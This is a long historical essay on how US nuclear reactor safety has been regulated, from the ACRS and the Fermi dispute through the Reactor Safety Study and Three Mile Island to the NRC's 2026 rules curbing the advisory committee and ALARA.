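No law required the AEC to publish this, and under Lewis Strauss it did not. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisers' conclusions to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. According to Bowen and colleagues, the Joint Committee then demanded the report. The AEC replied that the report was advice given before a decision, and offered a copy only if the members kept it confidential, which they declined to do. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for the report but did not receive it. Meanwhile,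 the company agreed to run tests on the points the advisers had raised. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to grant a construction permit. They called it conditional because the company would have to resolve the safety concerns before it could get a licence to operate.

The AEC argued that a construction permit did not allow a company to run the reactor, and that engineers could go on testing during construction. But a company with a nearly finished reactor has spent most of the money, and a regulator would find it much harder to refuse a licence then than to refuse a permit before construction. Labour unions in Michigan challenged the permit and won in the court of appeals in 1960. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1961 by seven votes to two, and accepted that the AEC could leave the final finding on safety until later.

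The committee's judgement in 1956 was independent, and the commissioners heard it. But the advisers had no way to reach the people who lived near the reactor. Without Murray, their doubts would probably have stayed in the files, as the 1949 advice on the hydrogen bomb did until 1974.

In 1957 the staff of Congress's Joint Committee proposed writing the ACRS into law and publishing its reports. The AEC objected that advisers might be less frank if outsiders could read what they wrote. The staff thought it unreasonable to suppose that experts would alter their findings because of publication, and pointed out that a published report would give the parties at a public hearing something to cross-examine. Neither side had much evidence. The frankest letter the ACRS had yet written was confidential, which slightly favours the AEC's argument, but the AEC had still granted the permit.

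Insurers and reactor manufacturers testified in favour of the committee. This fits poorly with the simplest version of Stigler's theory, because the insurers wanted independent experts to review reactors before insuring them, and manufacturers could not sell many reactors that nobody would insure.

The Price–Anderson Act, passed later that year, made the ACRS a statutory body and required it to review every application for a commercial power reactor. The AEC had to publish the committee's reports, except for classified material, and hold a public hearing on each case. The act also limited the industry's liability for an accident, so the companies gained a lot in return for the extra scrutiny. The AEC interpreted the law as covering every amendment to a permit or licence, but in 1962 Congress left amendments to the commissioners' discretion.

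The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a piece of metal lining came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt. The designers had added the lining late in the project as a precaution against melting fuel. The accident is weak evidence for either side of the 1956 dispute, because the advisers had complained of missing information about the design as a whole and had not predicted loose lining, and the company had run years of tests after the dispute.

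### From the site to the equipment

With its new standing, the committee used its influence mostly to improve designs. In 1959 it reviewed a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, cooled by an organic liquid, and would not call the project free of "undue public hazard" unless the plant had a more substantial containment. The applicant agreed to build one. In 1964, while reviewing the Connecticut Yankee plant, the committee worried that pressure could shoot a control rod out of the core and cause a surge of power. Designers of large water-cooled reactors changed their designs to prevent this.

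The AEC's siting rule of 1962 replaced the old formula with a dose calculation. An applicant assumed that an accident had released much of the core's radioactive material into the containment and that the containment leaked slowly. The applicant then calculated the dose to a person standing at the edge of the site for two hours. That dose could not exceed 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. These limits were for a rare emergency and were far above anything the AEC allowed in normal operation.

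Filters and water sprays that cleaned the air inside the containment lowered the calculated dose, which allowed the boundary to be closer to the reactor. Suppose that iodine determines the dose, that the dose falls with the square of distance, and that a plant without filters needs a boundary two miles away. Filters that remove 90 per cent of the iodine divide that distance by the square root of ten, to about 0.6 miles. An electricity company could now buy filters instead of land. The committee, which had been judging where a reactor should go, was increasingly judging what equipment would make one acceptable at the place the company had already chosen.

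In December 1962, Consolidated Edison asked to build a very large reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, said he wouldn't dream of living in Queens if there were a large reactor there. The company withdrew early in 1964, before the committee reached a verdict, so nobody knows whether the advisers would have rejected the proposal.

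The committee largely accepted the developer's view at Bodega Head, north of San Francisco, where Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build a reactor close to the San Andreas fault. When geologists found a smaller fault running through the excavation, the company proposed a foundation that would let the ground slip a couple of feet beneath the reactor building. In October 1964 the committee, whose members were part-time outsiders, concluded that the plant could operate there without undue hazard. The AEC's full-time regulatory staff disagreed because nobody had ever tested such a foundation, and the company gave up within days. Both groups had the same geological evidence, so the evidence alone doesn't explain their disagreement. The committee may have grown used to treating every hazard as a problem a designer could solve.

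### Burst vessels and molten cores

A pressurised reactor's core sits in a thick steel vessel. If the vessel burst, nothing would hold the emergency cooling water around the core, and flying steel might break the containment. In November 1965 the committee wrote to the AEC about reactor vessels in general. It considered a sudden failure very unlikely. But companies were ordering more and larger reactors, closer to cities, and the committee thought it prudent to improve how vessels were made and inspected and to work on designs that could cope with a failure.

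The letter went to Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report in 1945 and now chaired the AEC. Neither the AEC nor the manufacturers welcomed it, because every water-cooled plant on order depended on its vessel not bursting. Over the next few years the industry tightened its standards for building and inspecting vessels, but most plants never got a second safeguard in case one burst.

The next problem, decay heat, was harder to deal with. When operators shut a reactor down, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay goes on producing heat, at first about 7 per cent of full power. In a 3,000-megawatt reactor that is about 210 megawatts, and the core still gives off tens of megawatts hours later. If a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, and the emergency supply also failed, the core would melt. In 1966, while reviewing two large plants, Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point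 2 in New York, the committee concluded that a molten core of that size could probably breach the vessel and then the containment. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would move down into the ground, as if towards China.

This undid much of the reasoning behind the siting rule. Regulators had allowed reactors near towns because they expected the containment to hold whatever the core released. If a melted core could breach the containment, the town's only protection was the emergency cooling system that kept the core from melting. The calculation of dose at the site boundary assumed an intact containment, so it did not account for a breach.

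David Okrent, then a member of the committee, told the story in *Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1981). The members drafted a general letter calling for work on how to prevent and withstand a core melt. The commissioners did not want such a letter published and offered to set up a task force instead. The committee accepted and held back its letter, and it approved both plants after their designers had strengthened the emergency cooling. The law of 1957 required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on particular applications, but not general letters like this one.

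William Ergen of the AEC's Oak Ridge National Laboratory chaired the task force, whose members came largely from reactor manufacturers and AEC laboratories. The AEC asked it to examine how emergency cooling could be improved and what would happen to a large mass of molten fuel. In 1967 the group reported that emergency cooling systems of the kind then on order should prevent a meltdown, and it recommended improving them and doing further research. It acknowledged that the containment might fail if the cooling systems didn't work. It set aside the design of a structure to catch and hold a molten core because existing technology could not guarantee one.

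That choice was defensible on the evidence, because many engineers knew how to build a better pump and nobody yet knew how to build a reliable core catcher. But the group's membership still matters, because the manufacturers' engineers were judging whether their employers' products were adequate, and improving equipment the plants already had was the recommendation that cost those employers least. After 1967, the main question about severe accidents was whether the emergency cooling would work, and licensing reviews mostly no longer covered what would happen if it failed. The committee kept asking for research into molten cores, but the AEC's reactor development division, under Milton Shaw, was much more interested in the breeder reactor.

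### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

Nobody had tested emergency cooling on a full-sized reactor, because that would have meant deliberately destroying one. The claim that it worked was based on computer calculations and small experiments. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested a model with an electrically heated core about nine inches high. They opened a break in the piping and injected emergency water. Most of it bypassed the core and flowed out through the break.

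The manufacturers pointed out that a nine-inch model differs from a power reactor in many ways. The AEC responded in June 1971 with interim criteria. The main one required an applicant's calculations to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a critique the next month. Its leading authors on reactors were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist. Objections were also accumulating at hearings on individual plants, so the AEC called a single national hearing on the criteria. It opened in January 1972 and included about 125 days of testimony over some eighteen months.

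The critics could cross-examine witnesses and ask for internal documents, as the Joint Committee's staff had hoped in 1957. They found that many of the AEC's own specialists shared their doubts. William Cottrell and Philip Rittenhouse, who worked on reactor safety at Oak Ridge, were not confident that the interim criteria gave the assurance the AEC claimed. Staff in Idaho questioned the computer models, and some complained that headquarters had discouraged them from discussing the problem. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that no one had checked against full-scale experiments. He left his post at the end of 1973 and said his concern about reactor safety was part of the reason.

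These people had the same training as the manufacturers' engineers and worked in the same field, and many had supplied the data. So the agreement of 1967 cannot have followed simply from what everyone in the field knew. Some of the doubt arose later, from the Idaho tests, but some had already existed inside the laboratories and did not reach the public record until someone could question the staff under oath. The ACRS had asked for better evidence for years in letters that the AEC was free to ignore, and the critics got much more out of the AEC than the committee had, despite having far less technical knowledge.

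They got less in the final rule. In December 1973 the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees, limited how much of the metal could oxidise, and required more cautious assumptions in the calculations. It kept licensing reactors. Later experiments supported the manufacturers more than the critics had expected. At the end of 1978, in the first nuclear test at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, a purpose-built reactor in Idaho, the core stayed much cooler than the cautious calculations had predicted. The manufacturers had probably been right that emergency cooling would work if it came on as designed, but in 1967 neither they nor their reviewers had the experimental evidence to know that.

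The dispute added to the case for separating the promotion of reactors from their regulation. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The ACRS moved intact to the NRC, so it no longer advised an agency that also developed reactors.

### What the reviews have added since

The committee usually concludes that a plant poses no "undue" risk to the public. Whether a risk is undue depends on both facts and values, and for decades nobody had to say how much risk was too much. But the committee later drafted the first numerical safety goals for the NRC to consider.

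Under the NRC, full-time staff evaluate an application and draft a safety report, mainly by checking whether the design complies with the rules. The committee then examines the plant as a whole, mostly in public, and writes to the commissioners, who decide if the committee and staff disagree. In its report for the 2023 financial year, the committee said the NRC had fully adopted, or would adopt, about 85 per cent of its recommendations, and the rest in part. Individual cases are more informative than this high figure, which could equally mean that the committee is influential or that it recommends only what the staff will accept.

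NuScale Power applied in 2016 for approval of a small reactor whose modules sit in a pool of water. The ACRS discussed it at 40 meetings over four years and wrote 27 reports. In 2020 it found that the design could operate without undue risk but listed several unresolved problems. One concerned boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. Boron stays behind when the water turns to steam, so the water that condenses is nearly pure. If enough of it flowed back into the core, the chain reaction might restart. NuScale changed the design before applying for approval of a more powerful version in 2022, and the committee then recommended approval. The committee's review added to that of the staff, who had already examined the same application.

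Other reviews added little. Bowen and colleagues examined six early site permits, which approve a location before the company picks a design, and found that the committee had asked for action on only one. For that permit, at Grand Gulf in Mississippi, it wanted a clearer account of the danger from explosions on passing river traffic. For the eight combined construction and operating licences issued since 2000, the committee's reports came on average 2.5 months after the staff's advanced draft, in a process that took 85 months. Across the application types they studied, the committee's reviews took up roughly 3 to 11 per cent of the time. The committee cost $5.4 million in 2023, most of it to pay its federal staff. These figures omit the hours that companies and NRC staff spent preparing for meetings, which nobody publishes and which could cost as much again.

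The Nuclear Energy Institute, which lobbies for the industry, calls the reviews lengthy and often redundant. Bowen and colleagues, one of whom once chaired the NRC, think the data contradict the complaint about length, but they partly accept the complaint about redundancy. A committee that has approved a design learns little by approving it again at another site, so Bowen and colleagues would let it decline such cases.

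Officials have long disagreed about who should decide which cases the committee can skip. In 1974 the AEC asked Congress to let the commissioners choose what the committee reviewed. A year later the new NRC proposed letting the committee choose. Congress adopted neither plan, so the committee had to keep reviewing every case.

### The rule of November 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It directed the agency to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum. In the notice for a November 2025 meeting, the NRC's *731st Special Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2025), the committee stated that it was already applying this instruction. Minutes published by the NRC date the change to June 2025.

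The formal rule took longer. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that supports advanced reactors, listed it for April 2026, but the NRC didn't publish it until 17 November. The NRC issued it as a "direct final rule", a shortcut for changes that an agency considers uncontroversial. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026.

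The Vanguard USA summarises the rule's terms. The committee will do the reviews that the NRC thinks the statute requires, and concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The NRC will no longer have to send it applications to renew a reactor's licence. The committee also loses its three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research, and its right to recommend that the commissioners start work on a new rule and to get an answer within 90 days. The law allows up to 15 members but sets no minimum, so the rule requires at least seven. The committee had 14 members in 2017 and nine in the year before the rule.

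Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, a newsletter for investors, adds that the committee can no longer start general studies on its own initiative. The commissioners can still ask it for a particular review or study. Gayed approves of the change because, in his view, the NRC had over seventy years turned a board meant to catch unfamiliar hazards into a second regulator that rechecked finished work, at the expense of the companies that pay the agency's hourly fees.

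The NRC gave its own reasons in an announcement that Newsroom America reprinted as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Ho Nieh, the NRC chairman, said the rule focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most" and helps the agency make timely decisions. Greg Halnon, the ACRS chair, also supported the change and called it "reflective of our mission".

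His support may be sincere, and on licence renewals there is other reason to think it is. After eight of these reviews, the committee had decided on its own to drop a round of meetings, which cut the time it required of applicants and NRC staff by two-thirds. Bowen and colleagues, who defend the committee, had also suggested that the NRC revisit the requirement. But the commissioners appoint the committee's members, and the order came from the president. A chairman who disliked the rule would have had strong reasons to keep quiet, so his statement is weak evidence of what he thought about the rest of the rule.

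The savings are modest. The NRC estimates them at $16.1 million in total, or about $350,000 to $390,000 a year depending on the discount rate. Gayed reports a saving of 87.5 review hours for each of 85 expected renewals, about 7,400 hours in total, and another 73,100 hours from ending the reviews of safety research. On those figures, more than nine-tenths of the hours saved come from the research reviews, which never delayed any company's application.

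### Objections to the rule

The AEC's neglect of research on molten cores and emergency cooling is the best historical argument for keeping the research reviews. A regulator that decides not to study a problem will have no evidence of it later, and the committee was one of the few groups in a position to complain. Without a regular review, the committee can comment on the research programme when the commissioners ask.

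A similar objection applies to the loss of general studies. The pressure-vessel letter of 1965 concerned every plant. In 1966 the committee also observed that nobody had given enough thought to emergency planning, and this observation eventually led to minimum requirements for every nuclear plant. The new rule excludes off-site emergency planning and physical security from the committee's scope because the NRC considers such matters unrelated or only tangential to a facility's safety. The committee could presumably still raise a worry about vessels in a report on a particular new reactor, but it would find it harder to raise one about old reactors whose owners weren't applying for anything.

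If the committee is limited to what is novel or noteworthy, someone must decide what counts as noteworthy before the committee has looked. That is a problem with the limit, though it sounds sensible and Bowen and colleagues would also steer the committee towards new issues. In September 2025 the committee held a public meeting on cracks in the steam generator tubes at Palisades, a closed Michigan plant of an old and familiar type that its owner wants to restart. Residents telephoned to object. The committee found the owner's plan sound, but warned that conditions peculiar to the plant might have made the cracking worse and advised the staff how to deal with it.

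Bowen and colleagues, writing before the rule appeared, argued that the committee should have the final say on what it reviews. The commissioners know less about reactors than the committee, and would rely on advice from staff who might prefer that no one check their work. The commissioners' position has also weakened. A February 2025 order subjected the NRC to White House review, and the administration later dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Other commissioners told Congress that they feared being dismissed too. An official reportedly told the agency to "rubber stamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark to Congress and said that he had pushed back.

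The committee may also be becoming less open. Bowen and colleagues warned that White House limits on sharing draft rules might conflict with the committee's duty to meet in public. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of much of its licensing system, including the siting criteria, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The committee discussed the proposal with NRC staff at its July meeting. But in its letter to Nieh, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that it had also benefited from several closed subcommittee sessions. Outsiders cannot tell what members asked in those sessions about where reactors may be built, the subject on which their predecessors had once been strictest.

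On 1 December 2026 the comment period was still open and the rule had not taken effect. Objectors have stopped a rule of this kind before. In January 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) withdrew the part of another direct final rule that would have put an end date on the requirement that designers assess the impact of a crashing airliner. However, the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* reports that the end date came back in an ordinary final rule, set for 8 April 2027, with a provision for extending it after public comment. The NRC has likewise published an ordinary proposal alongside the ACRS rule, and will count any comments on the rule as comments on the proposal.

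The rule does not change the committee's duty to review each new power reactor and publish the result, which Congress imposed after the Fermi dispute and can change by statute. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act in the week before the rule appeared. The bill then went to the Senate. Under an earlier draft, the committee would review only the applications that the commissioners chose to send it.

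## 1967 to 1986: acceptable risk becomes a number

The ACRS had no figure for "undue" risk, but Reginald Farmer wanted one. He was a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, which itself developed reactors. At a conference in Vienna in 1967, he proposed replacing the usual test of a reactor's safety with a line on a graph.

In the usual test, a designer listed the accidents that engineers considered credible, such as the loss of outside electricity, and used them to decide what safety equipment the plant needed (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Designers did not have to plan for "incredible" accidents, such as a meteor strike. Farmer objected that there was no logical place to divide the credible from the incredible. An accident expected once in 10,000 years might count as credible, while a far worse one expected once in 20,000 years might not.

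Farmer's graph had the size of a radioactive release on one axis, in curies of iodine-131, and its expected frequency on the other. Accidents below a line on the graph were acceptable, and those above it were not. For a release ten times as large, the line allowed a frequency about 32 times lower. Suppose it allowed a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years, an average of 1 curie a year. It would then allow 10,000 curies only once in about 32,000 years, an average of 0.3 curies a year. The slope therefore reflected a value judgement that one large accident is worse than several small ones that release the same total.

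People can easily misread such a graph. A plant might have twenty possible accidents, each just below the line. It would pass every check but carry about twenty times the risk of a plant with only one such accident. To find the total risk, an analyst has to multiply the size of each release by its frequency and add up the results, as Okrent (1975) did in a letter on Farmer's criterion. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*, complained that people sometimes mistook the limit line for a description of how likely accidents were.

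### What people already tolerate

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested working out how much risk is acceptable from people's behaviour. He had earlier run Atomics International, which built reactors. In *Science*, he assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so an analyst could find the acceptable level in accident statistics. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit by what people spent on an activity or earned from it.

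Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as electricity supply. He also thought that the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk. He calculated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used this figure as a yardstick for nuclear power.

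The weak point is the assumption that people accept every risk they put up with. They may not know about a risk, or may be unable to avoid it. A miner whose town has no other employer hasn't shown how much danger he considers reasonable. Analysts could also ask people directly. In *Revealed Preferences*, a comment on Starr's results, Otway and Cohen (1975) named surveys as one way to find out what risks a society prefers.

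Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published such a survey in 1978. Their 76 respondents were members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses. The respondents judged the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, such as bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power, and said how safe each would have to become to be acceptable. They also rated the risks on nine qualities, including whether people took them voluntarily, could control them, understood them and dreaded them.

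The respondents thought most of the current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels of risk. They agreed with him that a more useful technology could carry more risk, and that voluntary risks deserved a looser standard. But they also applied a looser standard to risks that people could control, knew well or did not dread. They dreaded nuclear power and considered it unfamiliar and hard for exposed people to control.

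In a follow-up, 15 specialists in risk assessment judged the same 30 items. They ranked nuclear power 20th for risk, whereas the League members had ranked it first. The specialists' ranking followed annual deaths closely. The League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of all 30 items, so they did not rank it first because they thought it killed more people in a typical year. Many of them expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, which the specialists could fairly have disputed on factual grounds.

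The rest of the disagreement was about values. A technology that kills 50 people every year, one at a time, has the same average toll as one that kills 5,000 in a single day once a century. Someone can understand this and still object more to the second, and Farmer's steep line reflected the same preference. Seventy-six people from one civic group and their families cannot represent a country, but they do show that thoughtful people can know a technology's usual death toll and still reject that toll as the measure of its risk.

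### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers had been trying for years to calculate the chance of a reactor accident. General Electric ran plutonium reactors for the government at Hanford, and in 1953, Bartel writes, its director of statistics there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small failures, estimating the chance of each and combining the estimates. The company gave up on realistic figures within eight months. Its staff could not imagine all the ways a reactor might fail, and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

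In the 1960s the nuclear industry took up fault trees, which engineers had used on the Minuteman missile, and by the end of the decade General Electric was lobbying for probabilistic methods in civilian regulation. The regulator, the AEC, still distrusted these methods. Stephen Hanauer, one of its technical advisers, doubted that analysts could be sure they had considered every way a plant might fail, or that they had good enough data on failure rates. NASA was backing away from fault trees at about the same time because the results were so uncertain.

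The AEC had its own reasons to want a probability. Its 1957 report, WASH-740, estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, but offered little more than engineers' opinions on how likely that was. A 1965 update found that an accident at one of the larger reactors then on order could do much more damage, but the AEC did not release it until 1973. By then critics were questioning the AEC's experts on emergency cooling, and Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the limit on the industry's liability.

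Wellock (2021) reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that in March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the AEC had recruited to estimate the risk. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen was a paid consultant to the AEC, Saul Levine of the AEC ran the project from day to day, and the team worked mainly at the agency's headquarters, though the study's summary describes Rasmussen's direction as independent. About ten of the team's 60 members were AEC employees. The work took three years and cost about four million dollars, and the new NRC had taken over the project by the time the final version appeared.

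The team used probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the frequency of accidents from the estimated failure rates of parts and people. Besides fault trees, the team drew event trees, which begin with a mishap and trace what could happen next.

Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and that the core melts if the emergency cooling then fails. After the break, the event tree has one branch where the emergency cooling works and one where it fails. To find the probability of failure, the analyst draws a fault tree. The emergency system fails if both of its pumps fail or if its one valve sticks. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and the valve 1 time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Adding the valve gives 2 in 10,000, so with one pipe break every 1,000 years, the core melts once in 5 million years.

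But one fitter may have assembled both pumps wrongly. If the failure of one pump always meant the failure of the other, both would fail on 1 occasion in 100. The true figure lies somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and Rasmussen's team often had no data to narrow that range. In such cases it commonly used the geometric mean, here 1 in 1,000, although nothing about pumps makes that the right choice. With that figure, the cooling fails on 11 occasions in 10,000, and the core melts about once in 900,000 years, more than five times as often as before.

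### What the study concluded

The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team expected 100 reactors to be running by about 1980, which would make the chance of a melt at any of them about 1 in 200 a year. If each of the 100 ran for 40 years, the chance of at least one core melt would be about 18 per cent. The team expected most of these accidents to do little harm outside the plant. They accepted that the containment would eventually fail, as the ACRS had feared in 1966, but thought that the molten fuel would usually melt through the floor and that the soil would trap much of the radioactive material.

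A table in the summary compared these risks with familiar ones. An American had 1 chance in 4,000 of dying in a road accident each year, 1 in 2 million of dying by lightning, and 1 in 5 billion of dying in an accident at one of the 100 reactors. A graph showed the risk from the reactors as close to the risk from meteors. According to a footnote, the reactor figure included only deaths expected soon after an accident, so the table left out most of the deaths that a large release was likely to cause. The study estimated later cancers separately and presented them as too few to notice among the cancers that people would get anyway.

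The team wrote that it had made "no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks" and that a broader segment of society should decide. It was right to leave that decision to others. But placing reactors at the bottom of a table, far below lightning, encourages readers to accept them by Starr's reasoning. The table also leaves out all the qualities, such as dread and lack of control, that the residents of Eugene cared about.

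The team left some causes out of the trees and treated others roughly. It excluded sabotage because it could not estimate how often people would attempt it, and it covered earthquakes only briefly. In analysing human error, it dealt mainly with people who skipped a step or turned the wrong switch, and much less with operators who misunderstood an accident and so chose the wrong action. It modelled two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100 reactors of differing designs.

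In March 1975, as the team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling because the cables for several supposedly separate systems ran close together, and operators improvised another way to cool the core. The team added a short analysis of the fire and concluded that it did not change the overall result much. Later studies found that fires and earthquakes were among the largest risks at some plants.

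Bartel gives the three questions that risk analysts now use to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Anyone with better data can correct a poor answer to the second or third, but an answer to the first is harder to check. A regulator who learned the method from the same people as the manufacturer is likely to overlook the same causes. Their agreement would then be good evidence about the pumps, which both had considered, but poor evidence about the cables, which both had overlooked.

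### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the study as soon as the draft appeared in 1974, and Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, pressed the agency for an outside review. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven people under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They came from different sides of the dispute and included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had criticised the study in print, someone from the electricity companies' research institute, and a former head of safety research at the AEC.

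The group reported in September 1978. It called the method sound and a real advance, and wanted the NRC to use it more. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the team had greatly understated their uncertainty, which the published summary had given as a factor of five either way. The reviewers criticised the thin data, the statistical methods and the handling of failures with a common cause, and noted that nobody can prove that a fault tree is complete. They also found that the summary described the study poorly and was too easy to use as an argument that reactors were safe.

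In January 1979 the NRC publicly accepted these findings. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. Lewis and his colleagues had given a fully independent assessment, finding against a study that the government had paid for and the industry had quoted.

About ten weeks later, on 28 March, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned the flow down because an instrument appeared to show that the system was too full. About half the core melted. The containment held, and the public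 received very little radiation.

The accident revived the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and ordinary breakdowns, combined with operator mistakes, contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been the focus of the hearings in 1972 and 1973. Wellock writes that the study had identified weaknesses that later contributed to the accident. If the NRC had used the study to rank hazards, as the Lewis group advised, it would have had good reason to look harder at small leaks.

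The accident also supported the study's critics. The operators had deliberately reduced the flow of water because they misunderstood what was happening, and the trees represented this sort of error least well. The reactor also came from a different manufacturer than Surry's, and its steam generators held less water, so its operators had less time to recover.

The estimate of 1 in 20,000 is harder to judge. American power reactors had run for a total of roughly 400 years by then, so on that estimate the chance of a melted core was about 2 per cent. At a true rate of 1 in 2,000, it would have been about 18 per cent. The accident was about nine times as likely at the higher rate, which is a good reason to raise the estimate but does not prove it wrong. The judgement also depends on whether the study counted a core that partly melted but stayed inside its vessel. Both readings of the accident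 can be right, because an analyst can rank the dangers usefully and still be far too confident about their total.

### One-tenth of one per cent

After the accident the NRC set out to define how safe a nuclear plant had to be. The public commented on the ACRS's draft goals, and the agency tried out a preliminary version from 1983. In August 1986 the commissioners adopted a policy statement with two general aims. A plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of making electricity.

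The commissioners defined "no significant risk" as a percentage of the risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of that person's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

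Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so a limit of one-thousandth of that rate is 1 in 2 million a year. Cancer killed about 1 in 500, so the limit for cancer is 1 in 500,000 a year. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, the cancer goal allows one death among them every five years on average, or eight over 40 years. Cancer from other causes would kill about 8,000 of them in the same period. No doctor could tell which eight deaths the plant caused, and whether eight such deaths are insignificant is a question of values.

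The first limit is also very loose compared with the estimates in WASH-1400. WASH-1400 had put the risk of prompt death for someone living near a reactor at 1 in 5 billion a year, 2,500 times lower than the limit, though the two figures cover somewhat different groups of neighbours. A regulator who trusted the study would still have known before choosing the limit that existing plants would meet it easily.

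Both numerical limits apply to an average individual, so a plant with a thousand neighbours and one with a million can meet them equally well. Distance from cities, which Teller's committee had made the main safeguard, matters only through its effect on each person's dose. The limits also cover deaths but not people who would have to abandon their homes. Later the NRC adopted a supplementary goal of no more than one damaged core per reactor in 10,000 years. For 100 reactors that allows one a century, twice the rate Rasmussen's team had predicted.

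### The radiation-dose proposal of 2026

The safety goals deal with accidents. For the small doses that workers and neighbours receive in normal operation, the NRC set a fixed limit and required companies to go below it, keeping doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. According to Fortune (2026), ALARA has governed American practice for 50 years and other countries have adopted it. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to remove it.

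ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, in which the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, so no dose is free of risk. If the model is right, a company that has met the dose limit can still save lives by reducing doses further, and has to decide whether the reduction is worth the cost. NRC guidance values each person-rem avoided at about $5,200, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives as an example of a threshold for reasonable cost. A person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person. At $5,200 per person-rem, a company should install extra shielding that costs $100,000 if it would spare the workforce 30 person-rem, worth $156,000, but may reasonably refuse if it would spare them only 10, worth $52,000.

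In his May 2025 order on reforming the NRC, President Trump had criticised the linear model as lacking a sound scientific basis and told the agency to reconsider both the model and ALARA. In its proposal, the NRC declined to abandon the model because it found no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation is harmless. It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that such a threshold, if it exists, is no higher than 1 rem, whereas workers may receive 5 rem a year. Its staff had reached much the same view in 2012, and in 2021 the agency had rejected petitions to drop the model and ALARA.

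The agency changed its mind about how to act on the facts. It argues that "reasonably" has lost its meaning in practice because companies fear enforcement and keep reducing tiny doses with no clear stopping point. Many spend far more per person-rem than the NRC's own figure. The agency would replace ALARA with a series of dose levels below the legal limits, each with stricter precautions. Ho Nieh, the chairman, said the change removed ambiguity without lowering the safety standard.

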